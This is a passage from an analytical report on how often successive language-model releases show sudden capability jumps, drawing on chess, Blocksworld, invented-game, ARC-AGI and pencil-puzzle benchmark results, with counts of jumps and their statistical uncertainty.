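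Much of this difference had little to do with chess skill. The models without reasoning training lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for example by never naming a valid move. The reasoning models lost 24% that way. o3 was still a weak player, rated about 758 at low effort against an engine whose levels roughly match Chess.com ratings. This rating probably isn't comparable to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's, which was a thousand points higher, because the engines were different and o3 wasn't shown the earlier moves.

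Progress in chess also depends on how familiar the positions are. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from random legal moves and were not in the database. The last third had pieces placed on the board at random.

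Each newer model did better, but the gains shrank from one generation to the next, most of all on the scattered boards. When the models used little or no reasoning, their moves on those boards were no better than random. They also made far more illegal moves there, even though the rules are the same in every position. A tester who used only normal openings would have seen much faster progress than one who used scattered boards.

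### Reasoning models and Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades. The player lists the moves that turn one arrangement of labelled blocks, stacked on a table, into another. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. They ran most models both with and without a solved example in the prompt.

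| Model | Solved without an example (of 600) | Solved with one example (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 3 | 68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 143 | 101 |
| o1-preview | 587 | not reported |

The three GPT-4 models show no jump. GPT-4 Turbo did a little better than GPT-4 when given no example and much worse when given one, and GPT-4o did about as well as GPT-4.

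Whether Google's step from Gemini 1 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro counts as a jump depends entirely on whether the prompt includes an example. Without one, the score rises from 0.5% to 23.8%, an increase that passes all three working tests. With one, the score on the same problems rises from 11.3% to 16.8%, which passes none.

Then OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which solved 97.8% of the problems. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that it was GPT-4o modified with extra training in reasoning, which would make it GPT-4o's successor as a reasoning version of an existing model. Although the gain over GPT-4o is 62 percentage points, it passes only one of the three tests, because GPT-4o already solved more than 10% of the problems and o1-preview's score was less than three times as high.

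The jump is clearer on a disguised version of the puzzle. Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones, without changing the underlying problem. GPT-4o solved none of the 600 disguised problems, and o1-preview solved 52.8%. In case o1-preview had seen this disguise in training, they made another from random strings of letters, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%.

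But o1-preview did much worse on longer problems, solving only 24% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, which need at least 20 steps. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it 100 problems that had no solution, it recognised 27 of them as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54, though no plan could work. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. An ordinary planning program solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

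The jump carried over to at least one other planning puzzle. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up study, reports that o1-preview solved 94% of 200 problems in a puzzle with more possible moves at each step, and 52% when the researchers disguised the problems.

Newer models have since left little room for improvement on these small problems. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four problem sets from the same benchmark, including disguised Blocksworld. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged about 75%.

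Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, therefore wrote much harder problems, 45 in each of eight domains. Some of their Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps. Of the 360 problems, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The step from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 passes all three tests, and Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training in reasoning. They didn't test o1 or o3, the reasoning models OpenAI released before GPT-5, so some of the jump may have come earlier.

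Google's models improved more gradually on the same problems, perhaps because all three tested already reasoned before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161, Gemini 3 Pro 233 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Scores in individual domains were more erratic. On Floortile, a puzzle in which robots paint a floor, the models solved 4, 26 and 25 out of 45, so nearly all the progress came with Gemini 3 Pro. On Rovers, which involves managing exploration vehicles, they solved 6, 11 and 16. On disguised Blocksworld, the scores rose from 25 to 39 and then fell to 31.

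A long plan can require little foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This works for any number of blocks, so the challenge is mostly to carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

### Newly invented games

Chess and Blocksworld puzzles may have appeared many times in a model's training text, so two experiments from 2025 used new games. Verma, Huang and colleagues built the larger one, gg-bench, by having o1 invent 1,000 two-player games and write the code for them (*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, 2025). In one of these games, the players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. No two claimed squares may touch, and the first player who can't move loses.

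For each game, the researchers trained a program by having it play against itself. They kept only games in which one version of the program could beat another more than 80% of the time. They used the losing version as the models' opponent, so they knew a good enough player could win. The 80% requirement and other checks left 126 games. Each model played every game 30 times, with the rules, the current position and the legal moves in the prompt.

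GPT-4o won 8.9% of its games and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 9.5%. The reasoning models did far better, with o3-mini winning 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. If o1 counts as GPT-4o's successor, the step between them passes all three working tests, but it barely passes the test for a fourfold rise and would have failed it if GPT-4o had won 9.1% of its games.

The highest-scoring model, o1, also wrote the games, which may have given it an advantage, but DeepSeek-R1, from a different developer, came close. A bigger limitation is that these scores are averages over 126 games. A model could go from 9% to 36% by improving a bit at every game, or by mastering about a third of them and remaining very poor at the rest. Only the second pattern would contain many qualitative jumps, and the averages don't show which one occurred.

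Lunt's pilot was much smaller, but it included people. Lunt took chess, Go on a small 9×9 board and Connect Four, and invented a new game to go with each: Fantastical Chess, Shove, and Hugs and Kisses. The six players were four OpenAI models, a program that moved at random, and a team of five friends and relatives. Each person played each game at most once, so nobody could improve with practice. Every player met every other player once at each game, for 90 matches in all. A win was worth one point and a draw half a point.

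| Points scored at | Human team | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hugs and Kisses (new) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Go, 9×9 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shove (new) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Chess | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fantastical Chess (new) | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 23.5 | 27 | 14 | 12 | 5.5 | 8 |

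Lunt lists GPT-5's win rate as 30%, which is far too low. It is GPT-5's 27 points divided by all 90 games, but each player took part in only 30. GPT-5 won 90% of the points available to it, compared with 78% for the humans and 47% for GPT-4.1.

Nearly all the progress came in the last step. GPT-4.1 scored two points more than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 scored 13 more than GPT-4.1. As in the planning tests, the last step was a switch from a model without reasoning training to one with it. Lunt set GPT-4.1's reasoning effort to high, but GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, so the setting probably did nothing.

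Lunt wanted to test a theory about two kinds of thinking. "Shallow" thinking applies known rules of thumb and looks a few moves ahead. "Deep" thinking explores a large space of possibilities and discovers new strategies. Lunt believed that language models had improved a lot at the shallow kind and hardly at all at the deep kind, and made three predictions:

1. The models would differ less from each other on complex games than on simple ones.
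2. Compared with humans, the models would do worse on complex games than on simple ones.
3. The models would do worse on the new games than on the classic ones.

Lunt found mild support for the first prediction, but the points barely support it. On the two simplest games, Connect Four and Hugs and Kisses, the best model finished 7 points ahead of the worst. The gap was 5.5 points on the two chess games, the most complex, as predicted. But it was widest, at 9 points, on Go and Shove, which Lunt placed in the middle for complexity.

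The second prediction was more accurate. GPT-5 beat the humans 10 points to 5 on the simplest games and lost 8 to 9.5 on the most complex. The human players were beginners, and most had never played chess. They found the models' chess funny. In one game, GPT-4.1 lost its queen to an opponent who had only a king left.

The third prediction failed. The four models together scored 28 points on the classic games and 30.5 on the new ones. Lunt had expected GPT-5 to have memorized a lot of chess from its training text, but it had memorized too little to affect the result.

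A commenter objected that the models were clearly improving on complex games, which seemed to contradict the theory. Lunt replied that complex games need both kinds of thinking, so better shallow thinking helps there too, and that the prediction was only that the models would improve less on them. But this makes the theory hard to test, because any gain on a complex game can be credited to shallow thinking. The scores favour the commenter, since from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 they doubled on both the simplest games, from 5 to 10, and the most complex ones, from 4 to 8.

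## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games, 2019 to December 2026

Like Lunt's invented games, the ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar problems, but ARC Prize has run the tests on dozens of model releases. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, devised the first test in 2019. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are sets of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the o3 result

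An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

Language models hardly improved at the ARC-AGI puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

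The comparison with GPT-4o makes the change look more abrupt than it was. GPT-4o wasn't o3's immediate predecessor, because OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024. Other kinds of software could also solve some of the puzzles. In July 2024, ARC Prize announced that MindsAI, a team competing for its prize, had scored above 40%.

The version of o3 tested was a preview that differed from the one released to customers. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that ARC Prize measured weaker results from the public version in April 2025. GPT-5 scored 65.7% that August, still below the preview. The most famous jump on these puzzles was therefore not between two released models, though it did show early what released models would soon be able to do.

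ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leading models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's results table for June to November 2026 have the same score, 98.5%.

### The fast rise on ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025, ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format. A few months later it listed o3 at 6.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 8.6%. GPT-5 scored 9.9% in August, and Grok 4 about 16%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%. The leading models went from under 10% to over 90% in about a year, whereas general-purpose models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% on the easier test.

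Among Anthropic's Opus models, the rise was spread over several releases. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% in December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% early in 2026, and Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July. Starting from Opus 4, each score is between 21 and 32 points above the one before. The step from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 passes all three working tests, but the later two pass only the ten-point test because the older model was already well above 10%. Anthropic also released Opus 4.1 between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, so some of the steps between consecutive releases must have been smaller.

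Systems built specially for the puzzles improved just as quickly. Entries in ARC Prize's yearly contest have to work offline. ARC Prize announced the latest results on December 4, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) then reported that the contest's best score on ARC-AGI-2 had risen from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. These entries aren't successive releases in a developer's model line, so they don't belong in a count of jumps. But their scores suggest that the largest models aren't the only systems that can do well on ARC-AGI-2.

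### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on March 25, 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is not told the rules, the goal, or which patches of colour are objects. It has to try actions, see what changes, and work out what counts as winning.

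In cd82, one of the public games, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Another, ar25, is about mirrored movement. Every game has several levels, and later levels combine the rules from earlier ones in harder ways.

*Schema* (2026) lists 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games for its official tests of released models and keeps the last 55 for the competition. It matters which set a score comes from, because models may do better on the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

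At least two people solved each game without special training, but the "100%" that ARC Prize gives for humans doesn't mean that everyone who tried succeeded. momom2, a forum commenter who read the technical report, fairly objected that the people who set the baseline score 100% by definition. A model that scores 100% has matched the pace of a typical successful player, but the score doesn't show how many people failed.

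### The squared score

The score depends on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs. Only actions that affect the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points. For each completed level, the basic formula is:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, the results look like this:

| Model's actions | Level score |
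|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 10 | 100% |

Squaring penalizes a model that wins by trying everything. It also makes steady progress look as though it is speeding up. If four successive models need 80, 40, 20 and 10 actions, their scores are 1.6%, 6.3%, 25% and 100%. Each new model halves the number of actions, but the first improvement adds about 5 points and the last adds 75.

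A limit on actions can make the early part of the curve even flatter. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize planned to save money by stopping a model at five times the human action count, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under that limit, a model that needs 50 actions on a level that takes humans 10 scores 4%, and one that needs 51 scores zero.

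Later levels also count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, and the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A model that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck earns 3/15 of the marks, or 20%. The last two levels are worth 60%. A model that used to get stuck halfway and now finishes the game will therefore gain far more than half the marks.

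### The 2026 scores

The table gives the scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is meant to treat all developers alike.

| Developer | Model | Reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March | 0.26% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% |
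| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 | March | 0.25% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | July | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

The March scores come from The Decoder, the May scores from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the Opus 4.8 score from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the December scores from Faisal.

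The steps from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 both pass all three working tests if the score is treated as a solve rate. Astra's score was 8 times Sol's, and Opus 5's was 20 times its predecessor's. Sol scored 18 times as high as GPT-5.5, but the gain was only about 7 percentage points and left Sol below 10%. Its 13.3% on the public games would have cleared that threshold.

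The rise from Opus 5 to Fable 5.2, which scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3, looks like a third big step, but it may have happened over several releases. Anthropic sells Fable as a separate line, and Fable 5.2's predecessor is Fable 5.1. ARC Prize's results table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came with Fable 5.2.

Reasoning effort doesn't explain the two clear jumps. According to Zeng and colleagues, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both ran at high effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says there was too little time to try other levels. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both ran at maximum effort, but Astra still scored 38.6% at medium effort, about five times Sol's score at maximum. The step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to judge, because GPT-5.5 ran at high effort and Sol at maximum.

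Testing Astra cost more at medium effort ($48,090) than at maximum effort ($26,098), because at medium effort the model needed more actions to get through the games and each action required another request.

Squaring doesn't explain all of the rise from Sol to Astra either. If ARC Prize had used the plain ratio of human to model actions, Sol would have scored between about 8% and 28%. The score would be about 8%, the same as its actual score, if Sol played a few levels as well as a human and failed the rest, and 28% if it finished every level with 3.6 times the human's actions. By the same reasoning, Astra would have scored between roughly 60% and 80%. Even between the highest figure for Sol and the lowest for Astra, the plain score about doubles.

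The lower figure for Sol is probably more accurate. ARC Prize found that Astra's results were close to all-or-nothing, since a model that has worked out a game can usually play it efficiently. If the same was true of Sol, its low score mostly reflects games it never worked out, and squaring exaggerated the jump only slightly.

Google's score rose from 0.37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro in March to 49.8% with Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn. xAI's score rose in more steps, from zero with Grok 4.20 in March to 0.3% with Grok 4.5 in July, 2.1% with Grok 4.6 in August and 10.05% with Grok 4.7 in September.

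Many other models still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. In October ARC Prize recorded 0.2% for Inception's Mercury 3 Preview, 0.4% for Meta's Muse Spark Open and 2.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. A good score on the older puzzles did not guarantee a good score on the games. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2, 92.5% to 90.4%, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

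### Changes to the test during the year

In April, ARC Prize began comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this keeps one unusually good run from setting the standard. ARC Prize's changelog also records an increase in the cap on each level's score, from 100% to 115%, which lets a model that beats the human on one level make up for a level where it was slower.

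The new baseline can double a low score. If the second-best player needed 10 actions on a level and the median player 14, a model that takes 40 actions scores 12% instead of 6% for the same play. This makes the March scores hard to compare with later ones. The new rule may explain why Zeng and colleagues give 0.51% as the best verified score at launch, whereas The Decoder's highest figure from March is 0.37%. It could also explain the small rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

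The jumps of July and September are too large for a change in the human baseline to explain. ARC Prize would have had to nearly triple the number of actions in the baseline to raise Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% that way. Only the April rule change clearly affects this sequence.

The harness is a bigger worry. In July the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI used settings that kept the reasoning. In September ARC Prize began to report two scores for each model. The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. ARC Prize already used the name "standard harness" in May, but it is unclear whether models could keep notes in the same way before September. If they couldn't, part of Astra's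 lead over Sol comes from the notes.

The official results table is easy to misread for the same reason. Its ARC-AGI-3 column shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a difference of 92 points, but the second figure matches the Provider Adapter result. On the standard harness, the rise was 55 points.

### How the models played

ARC Prize records every action and, where the developer allows it, the reasoning behind it. In May its staff studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to see why both models scored almost nothing. They wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so they reran it in a mode that prompted it to explain itself.

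The most common failure was to identify what an action did without working out how it helped solve the game. By its fourth step in the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified one action that turned the bucket, and by its sixth, another that dipped it, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as the arcade game Breakout.

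Models sometimes cleared a level while acting on a wrong assumption about how the game worked. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions, on the assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but the model kept clicking on the targets. It never recovered and scored 2% for the game.

ARC Prize found a difference between the two models that didn't show in their scores. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 considered more theories and often named the right one, but didn't act on it. In the mirror game, it described the reflection correctly, then suggested the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong. So the models could already find parts of the rules while scoring below half a percent, much as some could start the Sudokus that none of them finished.

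In July, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It also beat five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize attributed its lead to better logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan on its own, though training on similar games could also have helped.

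Astra went further in September, writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the board and plan its moves. ARC Prize calls these compact symbolic world models. When the harness preserved its hidden reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The shorthand may be especially useful on the standard harness, where a model's own notes are its only record of what it has learned.

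These observations fit the scores well. The May models lost track of rules they had half discovered, while the July and September models wrote the rules down in a form they could calculate with. But a model that understands a game better will also describe it better, so the notation could be a result of the improvement rather than its cause. A harness built by Zeng and colleagues offers some evidence that the notation itself helps. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. With Opus 4.8 playing first and Fable 5 replaying the games where it did badly, the harness scored about 99% on the public games. The harness also did the testing and planning, and Fable 5 was a different model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules down. But it suggests that Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% on the official test, could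 do much better than that score implied.

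## Counting how often jumps happen

Anyone with scores for successive models can count the jumps in five steps:

1. Choose the games without regard to which models did well on them.
2. List the matched pairs, including the ones where nothing changed.
3. Fix the definition of a jump before looking at the scores.
4. Count the pairs that meet it.
5. State how uncertain the result is.

The arithmetic is easy, but suitable data is scarce because testers often change their settings between releases or don't rerun the old models. Pencil Puzzle Bench, which Waugh published in March 2026, is unusually suitable because it tests all its models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 300 puzzles with the same prompt.

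### Fifteen pairs of models

Waugh started from 62,231 puzzles of 94 types, collected from a Japanese puzzle community. A solving program had confirmed that each has exactly one solution. Waugh took 15 puzzles from each of the 20 most common types: five with the shortest solutions, five from the middle and five with the longest. The selection didn't depend on how well any model did, as the first step requires. Members of the community rarely post solutions, so models are unlikely to have memorised them.

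In the single-answer version, the model receives the rules, a solved example and the puzzle as text. It replies with a list of mouse clicks that would fill in the grid, and a program checks the result.

The 51 entries in the results include only 15 usable pairs of a model and its predecessor, because many entries are the same model at a different effort setting and others have no tested predecessor. Waugh didn't count jumps, so the counts below are original to this report. Kimi, MiniMax and GLM are models from three Chinese developers, and "thinking" means the tester switched on extended reasoning.

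| Predecessor and successor | Solved before (of 300) | Solved after (of 300) | Gain in points | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| o1 to o3 | 2 | 9 | 2.3 | none |
| o3 to GPT-5 (medium) | 9 | 18 | 3.0 | none |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 (medium) | 18 | 23 | 1.7 | none |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 (medium) | 23 | 28 | 1.7 | none |
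| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | none |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 (thinking) | 7 | 31 | 8.0 | crosses 10%, fourfold |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 18 | 82 | 21.3 | all three |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 13 | 4.0 | fourfold |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 60 | 15.7 | all three |
| Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 18 | 4.7 | fourfold |
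| MiniMax M2.1 to MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | none |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 | none |

No successor did worse than its predecessor, but in six pairs the successor solved at most one more puzzle. Two releases, Opus 4.6 with thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro, account for 58% of the extra puzzles that the successors solved.

The step from o1 to o3 doesn't count as a jump, even though the number of puzzles solved rose 4.5-fold, from 2 to 9. Two equally good models would split 11 solved puzzles at least this unevenly about 6.5% of the time, just over the 5% limit.

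### The rates and their uncertainty

| Test | Pairs that pass | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-point gain | 2 of 15 | 13% | 4% to 38% |
| Crossing 10% | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| Fourfold rise | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15% to 58% |

The intervals come from a standard formula for small counts, the Wilson interval. With n pairs, a share p that pass, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between these two values:

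(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 jumps in 15 releases, this gives 0.21 ± 0.17. The data are therefore compatible with a true rate as low as one jump in 20 releases or as high as one in three.

The choice of threshold also adds uncertainty. Three pairs pass with a five-point threshold, only Opus 4.6 with thinking passes with 20 points, and none pass with 25. The fourfold test is even more sensitive to the threshold, because four of the five pairs that pass it improved by a factor of between 4.4 and 4.7. Only Gemini 3 Pro would pass a fivefold test, and the rate would fall from 33% to 7%. The third pair to cross 10% did so by a single puzzle, since Sonnet 4.6 solved 31 and needed 30.

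The count also does not fully meet the third step. Some of these scores were already known when the thresholds of 10 and 4 were chosen, so the result is not a blind test. Writing down the thresholds now and applying them to models released later would be a stricter test.

These rates also combine 20 puzzle types, while people usually post about one game. A higher overall rate could come from small gains on every type or from a model suddenly mastering a few. The best solve rate by any model, in either version of the test, ranged from 100% on norinori, where the solver shades pairs of cells, to 6.7% on dbchoco, where the solver divides a grid into matching shapes.

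Waugh published the result of every run, so anyone could repeat the count for each type. But Waugh ran each model only once, on 15 puzzles per type, so two extra solutions are a gain of 13 points. If a model and its successor both have a 10% chance of solving each puzzle, the successor will still appear to gain at least ten points on a given type about 17% of the time. A count by type would therefore include many jumps that were just luck.

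### Imperfect matches

Several of the pairs aren't perfectly matched. The results don't list an effort level for o1 or o3, so the step from o3 to GPT-5 at medium effort may combine a new model with a different setting. The same may be true of the step from Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K2.5. The setting matters less for Google's models. Waugh ran Gemini 3 Pro at three settings, and it solved between 10 and 13 puzzles each time, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 60 passes all three tests whichever of those settings we compare it with.

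Failed requests also make the comparisons uneven, because Waugh counted a puzzle as unsolved if the connection timed out or the developer's server returned an error. This happened on 61 puzzles for MiniMax M2.5 and on none for M2.1. The difference hardly matters for this pair, because M2.5 solved only 2 of the 239 puzzles it did answer. With thinking on, the two Opus models lost 10 and 11 puzzles this way, too few to affect their result.

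The list also omits GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which nobody ran on these puzzles. They would probably have solved none, since they came out between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which both solved none. Adding them would then turn one step with no change in score into three and lower the rate of ten-point jumps from 2 of 15 to 2 of 17.

The choice of predecessor can have the opposite effect. GPT-5 replaced both OpenAI's ordinary chat models and its reasoning models. If we compare it with GPT-4.1 instead of o3, the score rises from 0 to 18 puzzles, and the fourfold test has six successes.

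### Why fifteen pairs are fewer than they look

The formula for the interval assumes that the 15 pairs are independent, but they aren't, because Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each appear twice, with and without thinking. If each release counts only once, there are 13 cases, and the ten-point rate is 2 of 13, or 15%.

Gemini 3 Pro also appears twice, first as a successor and then as a predecessor. If it scored too low by chance, the first step would look too small and the second too big. The same is true of o3, GPT-5 and the other models in the middle of a line.

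Developers also learn from one another and adopt similar training methods at around the same time. Eleven of the 15 successors came out between November 2025 and February 2026, and every pair that passes any test has one of those 11 as its successor. The other four, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, came out earlier. Someone who did this count in October 2025 would have found no jumps and might have expected none that winter.

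The interval should therefore be wider than 4% to 38%, though there are too few pairs to say by how much.

Some pairs should arguably be excluded, because models without reasoning solved almost nothing in a single answer, whichever release they came from. Without the two early GPT pairs and the two Claude pairs with thinking off, the rate is 2 of 11, or 18%. The remaining pairs are a better reference class for forecasting a new reasoning model, but there are fewer of them, and the interval runs from 5% to 48%.

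### The same pairs with a board checker

In Waugh's move-by-move version, where models could check the board as they went, the median attempt took 29 turns, and one took 1,221. The same 15 pairs give very different rates:

| Test | Single answer | Move by move |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-point gain | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Crossing 10% | 3 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Fourfold rise | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |

The clearest change is in Opus without thinking. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each solved 1 puzzle in 300 when they had to answer at once. When they played move by move, Opus 4.5 solved 1 of 30 and Opus 4.6 solved 9 of 30, an increase that passes all three tests. The improvement between the two releases only helped when the model could see its mistakes and correct them.

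Some of the other extra jumps may be noise. Most models played only 30 puzzles in this version, so three more solutions are enough for a ten-point gain. Gemini 3 Pro's jump came from solving four puzzles when Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved none, and chance could easily explain a difference that small. Server errors were also much more common. Opus 4.6 without thinking lost 20 of its 30 attempts to them and solved nine of the other ten. Waugh also gave Opus 4.6 with thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro a wider set of puzzles than their predecessors, so those two pairs aren't properly matched.

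Fewer cases pass the fourfold test here because it includes a safeguard against gains due to chance, which the ten-point test lacks. This makes little difference on 300 puzzles, where a ten-point gain means at least 30 more solutions, but the ten-point test needs a safeguard on 30 puzzles, where the same gain can mean only three more.

### The rate on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 games provide a second set of pairs. The standard-harness scores from March to December 2026 cover ten pairs within the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI model lines. ARC Prize's *Results* adds one more, an update to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If we accept Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon as predecessor and successor, the total is 12.

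| Developer | Pairs | Ten-point gains | Average gain per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1 (GPT-6 Astra) | 17.5 points |
| Anthropic, Opus line | 3 | 1 (Opus 5) | 10.0 points |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 3.4 points |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Google | 1 | 1 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 49.4 points |

Three of the 12 pairs (25%) pass, with an interval from 9% to 53%. Without Google's pair, which spans more than half a year, the rate is 2 of 11, or 18%.

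Both figures are higher than the 13% for the pencil puzzles, but the difference is too small to show that jumps are more common on ARC-AGI-3. Two sets of this size with the same underlying rate would differ by at least this much more than half the time. There are still reasons to expect a higher rate on ARC-AGI-3. The average pair gained 13.5 points there and 4.2 on the pencil puzzles, so there was more progress to divide among the releases. The ARC-AGI-3 data also covers most of the rise in scores, starting with every model near zero and ending with the best above 80%, while the pencil-puzzle data ends in early 2026, when the best model solved 27% in a single answer.

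ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring also shifts more of the rise in scores to the later releases. ARC Prize mostly tests the leading models, whereas Waugh's list includes weaker models that still scored near zero.

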